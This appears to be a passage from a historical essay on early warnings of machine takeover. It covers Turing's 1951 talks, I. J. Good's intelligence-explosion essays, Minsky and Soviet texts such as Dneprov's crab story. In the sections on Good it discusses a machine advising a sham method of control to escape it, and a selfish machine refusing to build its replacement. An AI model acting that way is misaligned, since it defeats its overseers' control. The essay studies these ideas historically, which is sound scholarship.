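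The machine also makes some choices from a random series of 0s and 1s. An experimenter can steer its development by fixing, say, ten of those choices. The chance that another machine makes the same ten choices unaided is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

so about one machine in 1,024, or more, would develop as well as the one the experimenter had steered.

Two remarks in this account come closer to the self-improvement argument than anything in the 1950 paper. Turing expects the machine to introduce new kinds of index after noticing features of the old ones. He also thinks that, late in its education, it will probably have investigated for itself how to choose when the indexes conflict, and may arrive at a highly sophisticated rule. The machine would therefore improve part of its own method, whereas Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights by a method that Samuel had fixed. But Turing does not describe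 the machine designing a successor, or say that each improvement would make the next one come faster.

Turing then assumes "for the sake of argument" that such machines are possible and asks what would follow. He expects great opposition, unless religious toleration has advanced a good deal since Galileo, and further opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thinks the intellectuals would probably be wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines' intelligence. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concludes that people should therefore expect the machines to take control "at some stage", in the way Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

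Turing gives reasons for expecting machines to become more intelligent, but almost none for expecting intelligence to give them control. He relies on Butler for that step, but Butler's machines gain power because people come to depend on them, not because they are intelligent. A foreign reader who did not know *Erewhon* would have found Turing's prediction that machines would take control without an explanation of how this would happen.

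| | "Can Digital Computers Think?" | "A Heretical Theory" |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to people | machines may surpass and humble them | machines take control |
| Reason given | a thinking machine might think better | machines do not die and can teach each other |
| Timescale | almost certainly within a millennium, if at all | soon after machine thinking starts |
| Turning off the power | mentioned | not mentioned |
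| Comparison | the pig and the rat | Butler's *Erewhon* |
| First known printing of the passage | 1999 | 1959 |

### Warning, joke or satire

Copeland calls the vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff", though he adds that it shows how well Turing understood the potential of computers when the only ones in existence were tiny. Copeland was judging the idea as it looked in 2004, so his verdict is little evidence of whether Turing meant it in 1951.

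In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that Turing anticipated many of today's worries about super-smart machines and mocked them gently, though with a serious edge. The Oxford article goes further and presents him as satirising both utopian and dystopian forecasts. Turing did joke about machines in public, telling the press that "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". He also had plenty to mock, since newspapers of the late 1940s and early 1950s predicted that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". One newspaper found a display of the pilot version of his computer design almost as frightening as the atom bomb.

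If foreign correspondents passed on the stories under those headlines, European newspaper readers could have come across the idea of machine rule around 1950 without hearing of Turing's talks. Newspapers around the world had reported Lord Mountbatten's October 1946 speech about an "electronic brain", so at least the subject of such machines had reached readers abroad.

The case for irony is weaker when one considers the talks separately. The pig and the rat in "Can Digital Computers Think?" are funny, but Turing also uses them to show that another species could in principle overtake people. He then explains why the machine is the more pressing case. The Oxford article quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but omits the rest of the sentence, in which he says that it is not astronomically remote and can give people anxiety.

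"A Heretical Theory" gives more support for reading Turing's warning as a joke, because *Erewhon* is a satire and he mentions it only in his last sentence. But Wiener cited the same novel as a serious warning, and Turing's "therefore" presents machine takeover as a conclusion from premises about learning machines that he had defended for years.

Gonçalves reads the talks, like the 1950 paper, as satire of intellectuals protecting their power. He thinks Turing seriously expected intelligent machines and hoped they would help distribute power more widely. The line about intellectuals and their jobs fits this reading well. "Can Digital Computers Think?" fits it less well, because there Turing humbles the whole species, not just intellectuals.

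Turing most likely believed his forecast that machines would take control, and enjoyed how uncomfortable it made people. He recommends no precautions in either talk, so he was hardly sounding an alarm. The forecast still counts as a takeover warning, and a reader in another country could have taken it literally, whatever his tone of voice.

### What listeners and readers could get in 1951

No recording survives, as the mathematician and Turing biographer Andrew Hodges confirms in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, so nobody can check that tone. King's College, Cambridge, holds an annotated typescript of "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the Turing Digital Archive's *Can digital computers think?* dates to the broadcast of 15 May. The BBC also kept a transcript. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, used the BBC transcripts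 to reconstruct the series, in which Turing spoke third, after Douglas Hartree and Max Newman. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her reissued biography of Turing, his mother Sara calls his talk the second in the series, but she leaves Hartree out.

A typical Third Programme broadcast had about 90,000 listeners in 1949, and poor reception kept the service out of remoter parts of Britain. Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster at Harrow who later became a leading theorist of programming, heard Turing and wrote him a four-page letter, mostly about the idea that programming a machine to think would resemble teaching. A foreign writer could have learned of the warning from the broadcasts only by being in Britain on one of the two evenings or knowing someone who was.

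A printed version would have circulated more widely than the broadcasts. The BBC's weekly magazine *The Listener* published abridged versions of some talks, and Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, cites its versions of two 1946 talks on computers, by Sir Charles Darwin and Hartree. The magazine does not seem to have printed Turing's talks. Hodges, in *The Alan Turing Bibliography*, lists no printing of "Can Digital Computers Think?" before 1999, and Jones also cites the 1999 edition. Someone would still need to check the issues from May to July 1951 to be sure.

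*The Listener* printed a fragment of the warning at second hand. On 24 May 1951, nine days after the broadcast, its reviewer Martin Armstrong reported Turing as saying that many people dislike the idea of a thinking machine and ask where "we" would be if machines could think. Armstrong disliked the idea too, but said that it did not frighten him and that he objected to it as a misuse of words. The part of the review that Jones reprints does not mention the power switch, the humiliation, the animals or the thousand years. A subscriber in Stockholm could have learned from that part that Turing had raised the question, but not how he answered it.

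The broadcast history of "A Heretical Theory" is less certain. The King's College catalogue entry in the Turing Digital Archive, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, describes it as a lecture to the '51 Society but gives no day or month. Copeland describes *The '51 Society* as a radio programme, citing his 2001 interview with Peter Hilton, a mathematician who was a regular on its panel. Newman and Michael Polanyi were also regulars, but Copeland does not say who took part on the day Turing spoke. Sara Turing calls the talk of 15 May her son's first broadcast. If she was right and "A Heretical Theory" was broadcast, it aired after that date.

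### The 1959 biography

Sara Turing included the text of "A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing's talk about machines taking control, in *Alan M. Turing*, which the Cambridge firm W. Heffer & Sons published in 1959. Copeland gives the pages as 128 to 134 and notes that Sara Turing introduced some errors. *Philosophia Mathematica* reprinted the talk in 1996, and Copeland's new edition followed in 1999. Historians sometimes describe Turing's talks as unpublished until the 1990s, which is wrong for "A Heretical Theory" but appears to be correct for "Can Digital Computers Think?"

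The machine intelligence volume of Turing's *Collected Works*, published in 1992, left out both talks, and the 1999 edition presented them together. A reader who had seen only those books could reasonably but mistakenly have concluded that both texts were new.

A foreign writer was unlikely to look in the biography for a warning about machines. Turing was still little known outside mathematics, and a library would have catalogued the book as a life of him by his mother. The talk comes towards the back, in the part on his scientific work. In the 2012 edition, that part opens with the chapter *Computing Machinery* (2012), which starts with a long quotation from John von Neumann about Turing's theory of computation. The sentence about control comes at the end of the talk, so a reader who skimmed the section could easily have missed it.

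The number of copies that went abroad is unknown. The second edition did not appear until 2012, when the new publisher described the book as "unavailable for many years". Thomas Drucker, reviewing it for the Mathematical Association of America, wrote that the original was "not hard to find". Both remarks concern the book's availability half a century later and don't establish whether a library in Moscow, Warsaw or Hamburg had a copy in 1960, though accession registers might. No translation, foreign review or foreign citation from before 1970 has been found, although a review in a mathematical journal could easily have been missed.

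| Passage | Route | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|---|
| People humbled by machines | hearing the talk | 15 May 1951 |
| The bare question of where people would be | review in *The Listener* | 24 May 1951 |
| People humbled by machines | printed text | 1999 |
| Machines taking control | hearing the talk | about 1951 |
| Machines taking control | Sara Turing's biography, in English | 1959 |
| Machines taking control | translation | none found before 1970 |

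A foreign author who finished a text before 1959 could therefore have learned of Turing's forecast of machine control only by word of mouth or from a typescript. From 1959, anyone who read English could have found it in the book, but a historian who proposes the book as a source should be able to show that the author had a copy or knew somebody who did.

### A handwritten phrase

One sentence in "A Heretical Theory" could help identify which text a later author used. In the 1999 edition, Turing says that intellectuals would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", which he explains as keeping their intelligence up to the machines' standard. The 1996 reprint in *Philosophia Mathematica* lacks the quoted words, so a modern author who quotes them did not take the passage from that reprint.

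Copeland's notes suggest how the difference arose. He worked from a copy marked "Typist's Typescript", on which somebody had added the phrase by hand, with a note in the margin that it came from Turing's own typescript. The typist had apparently skipped it. Any text derived from the uncorrected copy will lack the phrase.

The 1959 wording still needs checking in a copy of the book. The archive holds a version of the talk with pages numbered 1 to 10, a carbon copy numbered 96 to 101, and another typescript filed separately. The high page numbers suggest that the carbon copy belonged to a longer typescript, possibly of the biography. If so, it might show whether the phrase was already missing before the book went to the printer or was lost later.

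If the phrase is missing from the 1959 book, a Polish or German author of the 1960s who used the same words would have had another source, such as a typescript or a person who remembered the talk. If the phrase is in the book, the same words would be fairly good evidence that the author had read the book. The general idea of people struggling to follow their machines would be much weaker evidence, because it was already in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". The errors that Sara Turing introduced could be a better test than the phrase, since another author would be unlikely to make the same ones independently. Copeland does not list them, so someone would have to compare the 1959 pages with the typescripts line by line.

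## I. J. Good's essays of 1962 and 1965 on ultraintelligent machines

Unlike Turing and Wiener, I. J. Good described a machine that designs a better machine, which in turn designs a still better one. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and shared his interest in thinking machines. His best-known essay on the subject came out in 1965 in *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical surveys, but most of its argument had been in print for years.

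### The argument of 1965

Good (1965) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Most of the essay's 58 pages are about how to build it. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuits. He tried to explain how they would work by modifying the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a concept corresponds to a large group of nerve cells that tend to fire together. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, that several of these large groups can share.

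The self-improvement argument takes up a single paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.
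5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument is simple, but it isn't a proof, although Gizmodo calls it a "simple and elegant proof". The definition is acceptable, and few people would deny that designing a computer takes thought. The machine's ability to improve on its own design is less certain, because the definition compares it with one person at a time, while large teams design computers. A machine that outdid every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than a company employing a thousand of them. Good answered this objection in his 1962 essay, where he pointed out that machines could link up and act as one, while human committees have to rely on slow speech.

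The explosion needs a further assumption, that the improvements keep coming and don't shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a successor twice as intelligent, and each successor needs half the time of the one before. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and there is no limit to the number of doublings within it. Now suppose that the first successor is 50 per cent more intelligent, the next 25 per cent, the next 12.5 per cent and so on. Compared with the first machine, intelligence then rises to

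1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × … ≈ 2.4

and goes no higher, however quickly the machines work. Both sets of figures are invented, and both are consistent with everything Good says before he reaches the explosion. His paragraph gives no reason to expect one pattern rather than the other, so "unquestionably" is too strong. People would be left behind in either case, though, because the definition already says that the first machine far surpasses them.

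### The docility condition

Good raises the danger only in his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This condition implies that they would not know how to do so themselves. But they could trust the machine's advice only if it was already docile, because a machine trying to escape control would have reason to recommend a method that did not work.

In this paragraph, Good did not explain how to make a machine docile or how anyone would check that it was. He also left open whether its successors would be docile. This is a serious gap, because he expected people to design only the first ultraintelligent machine and machines to design all the later ones. He asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Elsewhere in the essay, he mentioned that the human race might become redundant and that the machine's enormous value might be negative, but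 he did not pursue either possibility.

The essay counts as a takeover warning because its condition that the machine be docile implies that people could lose control of one that was not. Good omits this condition in his closing forecast, which organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces. There he thinks it more probable than not that somebody will build the machine within the twentieth century, and calls it the last invention that people need make. The same web page quotes his earlier sentence about the last invention but stops just before the condition. A translator or journalist could easily have made the same cut, leaving foreign readers with an optimistic forecast and no warning.

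After stating the condition, Good finds it curious that people so seldom make "this point" outside science fiction, and adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. So he was not claiming to have thought of it first. In 1950, Asimov had described a chain of robot brains, each helping to calculate the next. A foreign author who made a similar argument could have developed it from the same kind of story.

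### An IBM lecture in 1958

Good had already described the intelligence explosion, and a much worse outcome, in a lecture to IBM researchers at Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the lecture as a research report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), on 2 June 1959. The report is mainly about the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming.

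On the last page of the text, Good supposes that somebody has built a good enough machine for, say, $100 million and set it to designing a better one. Then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people will no longer need to work. The result may be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. He considers it important to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

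The warning in the 1958 lecture is clearer than the one in the 1965 essay. Good's remedy in 1958 was for people to give the machines the right aim, whereas in 1965 it was for them to ask the machine how to control it. The earlier remedy is close to Wiener's 1960 advice to be sure of a machine's purpose before starting it. But Good did not say what might go wrong if people chose the aim badly, so the lecture contains at most the beginning of a warning about giving machines the wrong purpose.

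Good suggested one practical precaution, which was to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a critical size, so there would be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many. He considered simulation work especially important because it would lengthen this interval and give people a chance to adapt.

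The lecture also contains an idea that could have strengthened the argument. Good says that a system learns if it tends to improve its procedure based on experience. The method it uses to change the procedure is itself a procedure, of "type II", and the system may learn to improve that too. Samuel's checkers program improved its play by a fixed method. A machine that also improved the method would get better at improving, which is one way to get an explosion. But Good introduces this idea while discussing the layers of the brain and does not return to it when he reaches the explosion eight pages later.

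The IBM report was hard to find outside computer laboratories, and the number of copies that went abroad is unknown. The idea may also have been in print earlier. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good cites both the report and page 107 of the 1951 volume of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for the "explosive development" of science. That page needs to be checked before the argument can be dated to 1959. The journal was in many university libraries outside Britain.

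### A lizard, a baby and Newton

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) is seven pages long and more playful than the 1965 essay. Good thinks the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably then build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby. A further small percentage increase in cost would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. There would then "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", meaning that science would develop far faster than ever before. Medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next, and human scientists might be sidelined.

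The step from an ordinary baby to Newton suggests a reason, missing from the 1965 essay, why machines would not stop at the human level. Good guesses, in terms of cost, that the difference between an average person and a genius is small compared with the difference between a lizard and a baby. He gives no evidence for this.

In a note, Good considers one possible obstacle, that a brain with too many nerve cells might be impossible to organise, just as a business or country can be too large to organise. This would explain why genius is allied to madness and why people in general are not much more intelligent. He prefers other explanations, such as that geniuses are often maltreated when young, or that a larger head would make people top-heavy. In the main text, he thinks it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling below the level of gifted people. If it does, he expects the intelligence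 explosion to come from specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way to remove the ceiling.

Alan Mayne, the anthology's associate editor, added an objection in brackets at the end. Some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them, and people might have an advantage because some of their experiences cannot be put into machine language. His example was psychical research, but the objection matters more if designing the next machine is such a problem, because the explosion would then slow down or stop.

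Good says little about danger. He expects the machines to make useful political and economic suggestions if they are properly "motivated", and thinks they would need to make them because their existence would cause overpopulation and unemployment. He anticipates the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot be motivated, and replies that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated and that machines may be able to feel after all.

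Good also sees that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one to replace it. His solution is to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. This would keep progress going, but people would then have a growing, selfish machine.

His other worry is that machines might come into conflict with each other. He therefore wants there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations. If the first two are American and Russian, he expects them to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He doesn't mention either government agreeing to this merger, which he calls "a possible route to world government". It is the closest the essay comes to a takeover, but he presents it as good news and ends with the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!"

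| | 1959 report | 1962 essay | 1965 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine designs a better one | yes | yes | yes |
| What follows | an "explosion" | "explosive development in science" | an "intelligence explosion" |
| "Ultraintelligent machine" and "last invention" | no | no | yes |
| Worst outcome mentioned | extermination of the human race | conflict between machines | people become redundant |
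| Safeguard | an aim of serving people | control by the United Nations | a docile machine |
| Expected date | about 1972 to 1988 | 1978 | probably before 2001 |

The dates in the 1959 column are counted from the lecture, using Good's guess of twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. He made that guess assuming the work would succeed within a century.

A foreign reader who knew only the 1962 essay would therefore have had nearly the whole self-improvement argument, with hardly any warning attached.

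### The anthology in German and French

Good's 1962 essay on artificial intelligence appeared in *The Scientist Speculates: An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962), a collection of 123 short items meant for a wide public. Contributors included the physicists Eugene Wigner and David Bohm, and the writers Arthur Koestler, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. One chapter deals with telepathy and precognition. Good's essay is number 65, between two short pieces by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge. In one, Selfridge claims the ocean floor for scientists, and in the other he proposes paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job.

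*I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (Good, 2003) records a New York edition in 1963, an American paperback in 1965, a German translation published by Econ in Düsseldorf in 1965, and a French translation published by Dunod in Paris in 1967. The entry misspells both the English title and the London publisher's name, so the two foreign dates should be checked against the books. It does not give the translations' titles, translators or contents, so it remains unclear whether either includes the essay on artificial intelligence.

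Both books probably include the essay, though only a contents page can confirm it. The essay was short, topical and by the general editor. A publisher who wanted a shorter book could more easily have cut other items, such as the rules for writing informative English, "Deliberate Misplints" or the technical mathematics. Even if a publisher had dropped 41 of the 123 items at random, the essay would have had a two in three chance of being kept.

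| | If the essay is included | If the essay is missing |
|---|---|---|
| German edition, 1965 | readers of German had the self-improvement argument from 1965 | the edition is excluded as a source of the argument |
| French edition, 1967 | readers of French had it from 1967 | the edition is excluded as a source of the argument |
| The claim that Good's argument went untranslated | false, though it may hold for the 1965 essay | still possible |
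| German or French texts finished before these editions | not affected | not affected |

A translation that includes the essay may still lack Good's notes or Mayne's objection. The notes cite the IBM report and the 1951 journal page, so without them a German reader could have read about the intelligence explosion but would not have known where to find the warning about extermination.

Readers on the Continent could also get the book in English from 1962. Its London publisher, Heinemann, had an office in The Hague. Its contributors included the chemist Félix Serratosa, who worked in Barcelona, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If they received copies, as contributors usually do, the essay reached Spain and Italy that year. Scientists who read English could therefore have read the essay as early as 1962, whatever the translations contain.

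### Whether the 1965 essay was translated

No translation of the 1965 essay before 1970 is known, but there is little evidence that none existed. Good's list notes an Italian translation of his paper on kinds of probability, and Spanish and Danish translations of another on fallacious arguments, so he evidently recorded translations when he heard of them, even into a language as small as Danish. For the 1965 essay, he lists only the English publication.

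Good may not have heard of every translation, particularly any that a Soviet publisher issued without asking him or that a laboratory made for its own staff. The list is also selective, as it has no entry for the 1951 page that he himself cites.

Several reference works could show whether Good's essays were available in translation before 1970. The Soviet *Referativnyi zhurnal* and the French *Bulletin signalétique* summarised foreign scientific papers, and either might mention a translation or summarise Good's argument. A search of German and Japanese library catalogues would have to include collections of essays on computers and cybernetics.

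A summary of Good's essay might not have included his argument. The abstract in Virginia Tech's online record, which reproduces part of his introduction, mentions human survival, the subassembly theory and machines that design later machines, but not the intelligence explosion or the condition that the machine be docile. A foreign abstract written for brain researchers might well have omitted both too.

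English readers may have seen some of the material before 1965. According to the author's note quoted by flyingpenguin, the essay grew out of talks in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineering meeting in January 1963. Good finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. Good's list includes a twelve-page preprint from the January meeting, held in New York, and describes the 1965 essay as a much expanded version of it. The preprint's title refers to semantics and the economical construction of an artificial intelligence, but whether the text already discussed the intelligence explosion needs checking. The drafts matter only for a writer who knew Good or knew someone he had sent a copy to.

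### Marvin Minsky's article and other possible carriers

The idea may have spread further through a better-known article, "Artificial Intelligence", which the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky published in the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*. The article combines the self-improvement argument with a takeover warning, and it appeared in a magazine with far more readers than *Advances in Computers*. Minsky wrote that programs with a real ability to improve themselves would set off "a rapid evolutionary process", in which the machine's model of itself would improve along with the machine. He thought it unreasonable to expect machines to come close to human intelligence and then stop, and he left open whether people could keep control of them.

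Minsky very probably knew Good's argument. Good and colleagues thank him as one of three editorial consultants to the anthology. He handled many of the American contributions, wrote two of his own, and had suggested making it a book when Good was thinking of a periodical. This doesn't prove he took the idea from Good, since he had been working on learning machines for years. But a foreign author who borrowed from Minsky may still have been borrowing indirectly from Good.

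The September 1966 issue, on information and computers, came out as a book called *Information* the same year. A German translation may have followed in 1967 and a Russian one in 1968, but both dates are unconfirmed. If the Russian date is right and the book includes Minsky's closing pages, Soviet readers had a version of the argument in translation by 1968, too late to explain anything published in the 1950s or early 1960s.

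Good's own article in *New Scientist* is less likely to have spread the idea of an intelligence explosion than its date suggests. Good lists it as "Logic of man and machine", two pages in the issue of 15 April 1965, and lists a later note to the magazine, "The library index", as a supplement to it. Both titles suggest puzzles in logic, and the article may be about whether logic limits machines rather than how machines will affect society. It needs to be read before it is cited as a source for the intelligence explosion. So does "The human preserve", a 1964 talk on extraterrestrial life, also on Good's list, that appeared in the British magazine *Spaceflight* in 1965.

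Arthur C. Clarke could also have spread the idea, since he had contributed to the anthology and wrote for a huge audience. In *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in December 1968, he described the thinking machine as the old dream "most fraught with promise and peril". No translation of the article before 1970 is confirmed, and any that did appear would have had little time to influence anyone within the period.

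In France, the obvious person to look at is Jacques Bergier, a chemical engineer who popularised unusual scientific ideas and wrote for the magazine *Planète*. He read English, and a book that mixed computers with telepathy would have suited him. His bestseller with Louis Pauwels, *Le Matin des magiciens*, came out in 1960, too early to have used the anthology, and it is unconfirmed whether he used it later in the decade. The best place to look is *Planète* from 1962 onwards. A citation there before 1967 would show that the English edition had reached French readers before the translation.

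### Details that identify the source

The word "explosion" is poor evidence of borrowing from Good. After 1945 anyone might have chosen it for a process that feeds on itself, and Turing had already compared lively minds to an atomic pile. Some other details are much more distinctive:

| Detail in a foreign text | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| the last invention, or a machine docile enough to explain how to control it | the 1965 essay |
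| the lizard, the baby and Newton | the 1962 essay |
| a summit conference of American and Russian machines | the 1962 essay |
| a $100 million machine followed by Utopia or extermination | the 1959 report |
| a machine that improves its model of itself | Minsky's 1966 article |

A German author who wrote about the last invention in 1966 had therefore gone beyond what the Econ anthology contained, even if it included the whole 1962 essay. If an author wrote only that machines would build better machines, the idea could have come from any of these texts, from fiction or from the author's own thinking.

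Ideas could also travel from Poland to Good. In his 1962 essay, he credits a 1957 work on cybernetics and biology, published in Warsaw by Mieczysław Choynowski, with the suggestion that a machine for posing problems might be more economical than one for solving them. A similarity between Good and a Polish author, such as Stanisław Lem in his 1964 discussion of amplified intelligence, could therefore have a Polish source. Good's 1965 essay appeared too late to have influenced Lem's discussion.

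## Soviet and Polish texts, 1957–1964

Soviet and Polish takeover warnings may have drawn on English sources even before translations were available. In the early 1950s, readers in both countries could not buy Wiener's books in their own languages, but critics who attacked him in print had to describe what he had written, and some people read him in English years before any translation came out.

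### What readers could learn from the attacks

Agapov's article of May 1950 never uses the word "cybernetics", and in it he admits that he knows "no details" about Wiener (T-invariant, 2023). He writes about capitalists who want robots to replace their workers and mechanical soldiers to oppress them. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii soon went further. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), he cited Wiener's remark that computers would devalue the human brain, and claimed that "semanticists-cannibals" had concluded from it that the larger part of humanity must be exterminated. By about 1951, Soviet readers could therefore have met the idea of machines that threaten humanity, from critics who had not read Wiener. In these critics' accounts, the machines served the capitalists and had no aims of their own.

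A more informative attack, "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", appeared in the philosophy journal *Voprosy filosofii* in 1953 under the pen name Materialist. Shpakovsky (2023), in *Komu sluzhit kibernetika*, reprints it. Materialist wanted to discredit cybernetics, but a patient reader could have learned a good deal from the article:

- Electronic computers choose their next operation according to intermediate results, and do in minutes what takes highly qualified mathematicians a week.
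- Cyberneticists think that the brain, with 15 billion cells, differs only in quantity from the largest computer, with 23,000 valves. A more cautious Harvard professor compares the most complex computer to the nervous system of a flatworm.
- Wiener expects a new industrial revolution to devalue the human brain.
- Edmund Berkeley, an American writer on computers, doubts that robots are dangerous in themselves, but sees great danger if people hostile to society gain control of them.

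The passage on the devalued brain is a long quotation from Wiener's introduction to *Cybernetics*. Berkeley's remark at least raised the question of whether robots could be dangerous without a human master.

Materialist also exaggerates, and so comes closer to a takeover warning than the American sources do. It says that once the workers have gone, "giant brains" will direct all the other machines, with a few administrators and scientists to look after them. The American admiral C. Turner Joy had suggested that a mechanical brain might one day help analyse international problems. Materialist turns this into machines that sit at the conference table instead of American diplomats. A reader who took the joke seriously would have found a warning against delegating diplomacy to machines, which Joy never gave. Materialist then dismisses the prospect of robots replacing people: "Fortunately for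 humanity, this danger does not threaten it."

The article leaves out Wiener's reference to Samuel Butler, his call for a society based on something other than buying and selling, and his admission that he had very little hope. It even says that he placed great hopes in the new revolution. These distortions can help a historian identify an author's source. A Soviet author of the mid-1950s who describes Wiener as looking forward to a world without workers probably relied on this article or one like it, while one who mentions Butler alongside Wiener more likely had seen the book or talked to somebody who had.

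Materialist gives the English title of *Cybernetics* and the date 1949, so readers knew what to ask for. They would have had trouble finding it, because libraries had withdrawn the book after Agapov's attack. But Materialist quotes from both the introduction and the last chapter, so at least one hostile critic had a copy or long extracts.

Computer specialists had better access to Western work. The mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the military engineer Anatolii Kitov read Wiener in the classified sections of military research libraries. In August 1955 they published a defence of cybernetics in *Voprosy filosofii*. Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, calls the article the first positive coverage of the subject in the Soviet scientific press. Other information on computers had never been secret. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, found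 that a Soviet mathematical journal printed a complete outline of the stored-program computer in 1949, taken from open Western publications.

In the same issue of *Voprosy filosofii*, an article by the philosopher Ernst Kolman named the 1953 attack and called such articles one-sided. A Czech translation, *Co je to kybernetika*, appeared in 1956. Historians still disagree about how badly cybernetics suffered. In *K istorii kibernetiki v SSSR*, Krushanov (2021) proposes revising the usual view that Soviet philosophers persecuted it. Soviet critics of cybernetics had put one of Wiener's social warnings into Russian five years before his publishers did.

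### Dneprov's crabs

The physicist Anatoly Dneprov had written about a machine that its maker could not control before his 1961 story, which misreads a page of Turing. In the earlier story, "Crabs on the Island", an engineer named Cookling and his companion Bud land on a tropical island with ten crates, and their ship will return in three weeks. Cookling sets out heaps of metal and a small crab-shaped machine, and by morning there are two crabs.

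Each crab uses the metal to build copies of itself. At an illustrative rate of one copy per crab per day, a single crab would become 1,024 after ten days and about two million after three weeks, so the metal would run out long before the ship came back. Cookling is counting on this shortage. The copies are slightly inaccurate, so some crabs are better at seizing metal, and once it is scarce they take one another apart for it. He expects this struggle to breed a perfect weapon, which an army could release to eat the enemy's tanks and guns. Instead, the crabs grow bigger and more aggressive, and one of them kills Cookling while going for his metal teeth.

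"Crabs on the Island" counts as a takeover warning in a small way, because the machines escape human control, though only on one island. The crabs never become more intelligent than people, and they don't rebel, since Cookling built them to collect metal. He failed to consider that he was carrying some himself. The story is mainly a warning about giving machines the wrong purpose, and their maker cannot predict what they will do because they evolve.

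The usual date for Dneprov's story is 1958, but Schlock Value's *“Crabs Take Over the Island” by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021) gives its first publication as a 1959 Russian anthology. The date matters because both of Wiener's books came out in Russian in 1958. Dneprov could easily have read them before finishing a story for the anthology, but perhaps not before submitting it to a magazine in 1958.

Even the later date would not make Wiener the likely source. The Russian translation of *Cybernetics* followed the 1948 edition, and Wiener added the chapter on self-reproducing machines only in 1961. Dneprov could have taken the idea of a wish that rebounds on the person who makes it from the monkey's paw in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, but such wishes are common in fairy tales. Dneprov's crab story also used the idea that copying errors could let machines evolve five or six years before Wiener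 explained it in plain language in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964).

The idea of a self-copying machine probably came from the United States. John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but only a few specialists knew of it until John Kemeny described it in *Scientific American* in 1955, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The following year Edward Moore made the first known proposal for using one. His artificial plants would live by the sea, gather their own materials, copy themselves and then be harvested. Dneprov worked at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences (Larque Press, 2018), so he may well have had access to *Scientific American*. A still closer American precedent is Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), in which automatic factories build small killing machines, then begin to design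 new and more dangerous types by themselves.

The villain, an engineer called Cookling who breeds metal-eating weapons, need not have come from a foreign source. He closely fits the picture of capitalists and their mechanical soldiers that Soviet newspaper readers had known since 1950.

Dneprov wrote his warning before Wiener's 1960 article or any of Wiener's pages on reproducing machines were in print, so he could not have drawn on them. He most likely took the self-copying machine from English-language work by Kemeny or Moore, perhaps through a Soviet summary, and worked out for himself what would happen to the man who released it.

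### Kolmogorov's lecture

Andrei Kolmogorov, who had put probability theory on its modern foundations, spoke on "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961. The bibliography at Math.ru lists a summary that the university duplicated on 1 March. The main points were fixed by that date, so any source for them must have been available before then.

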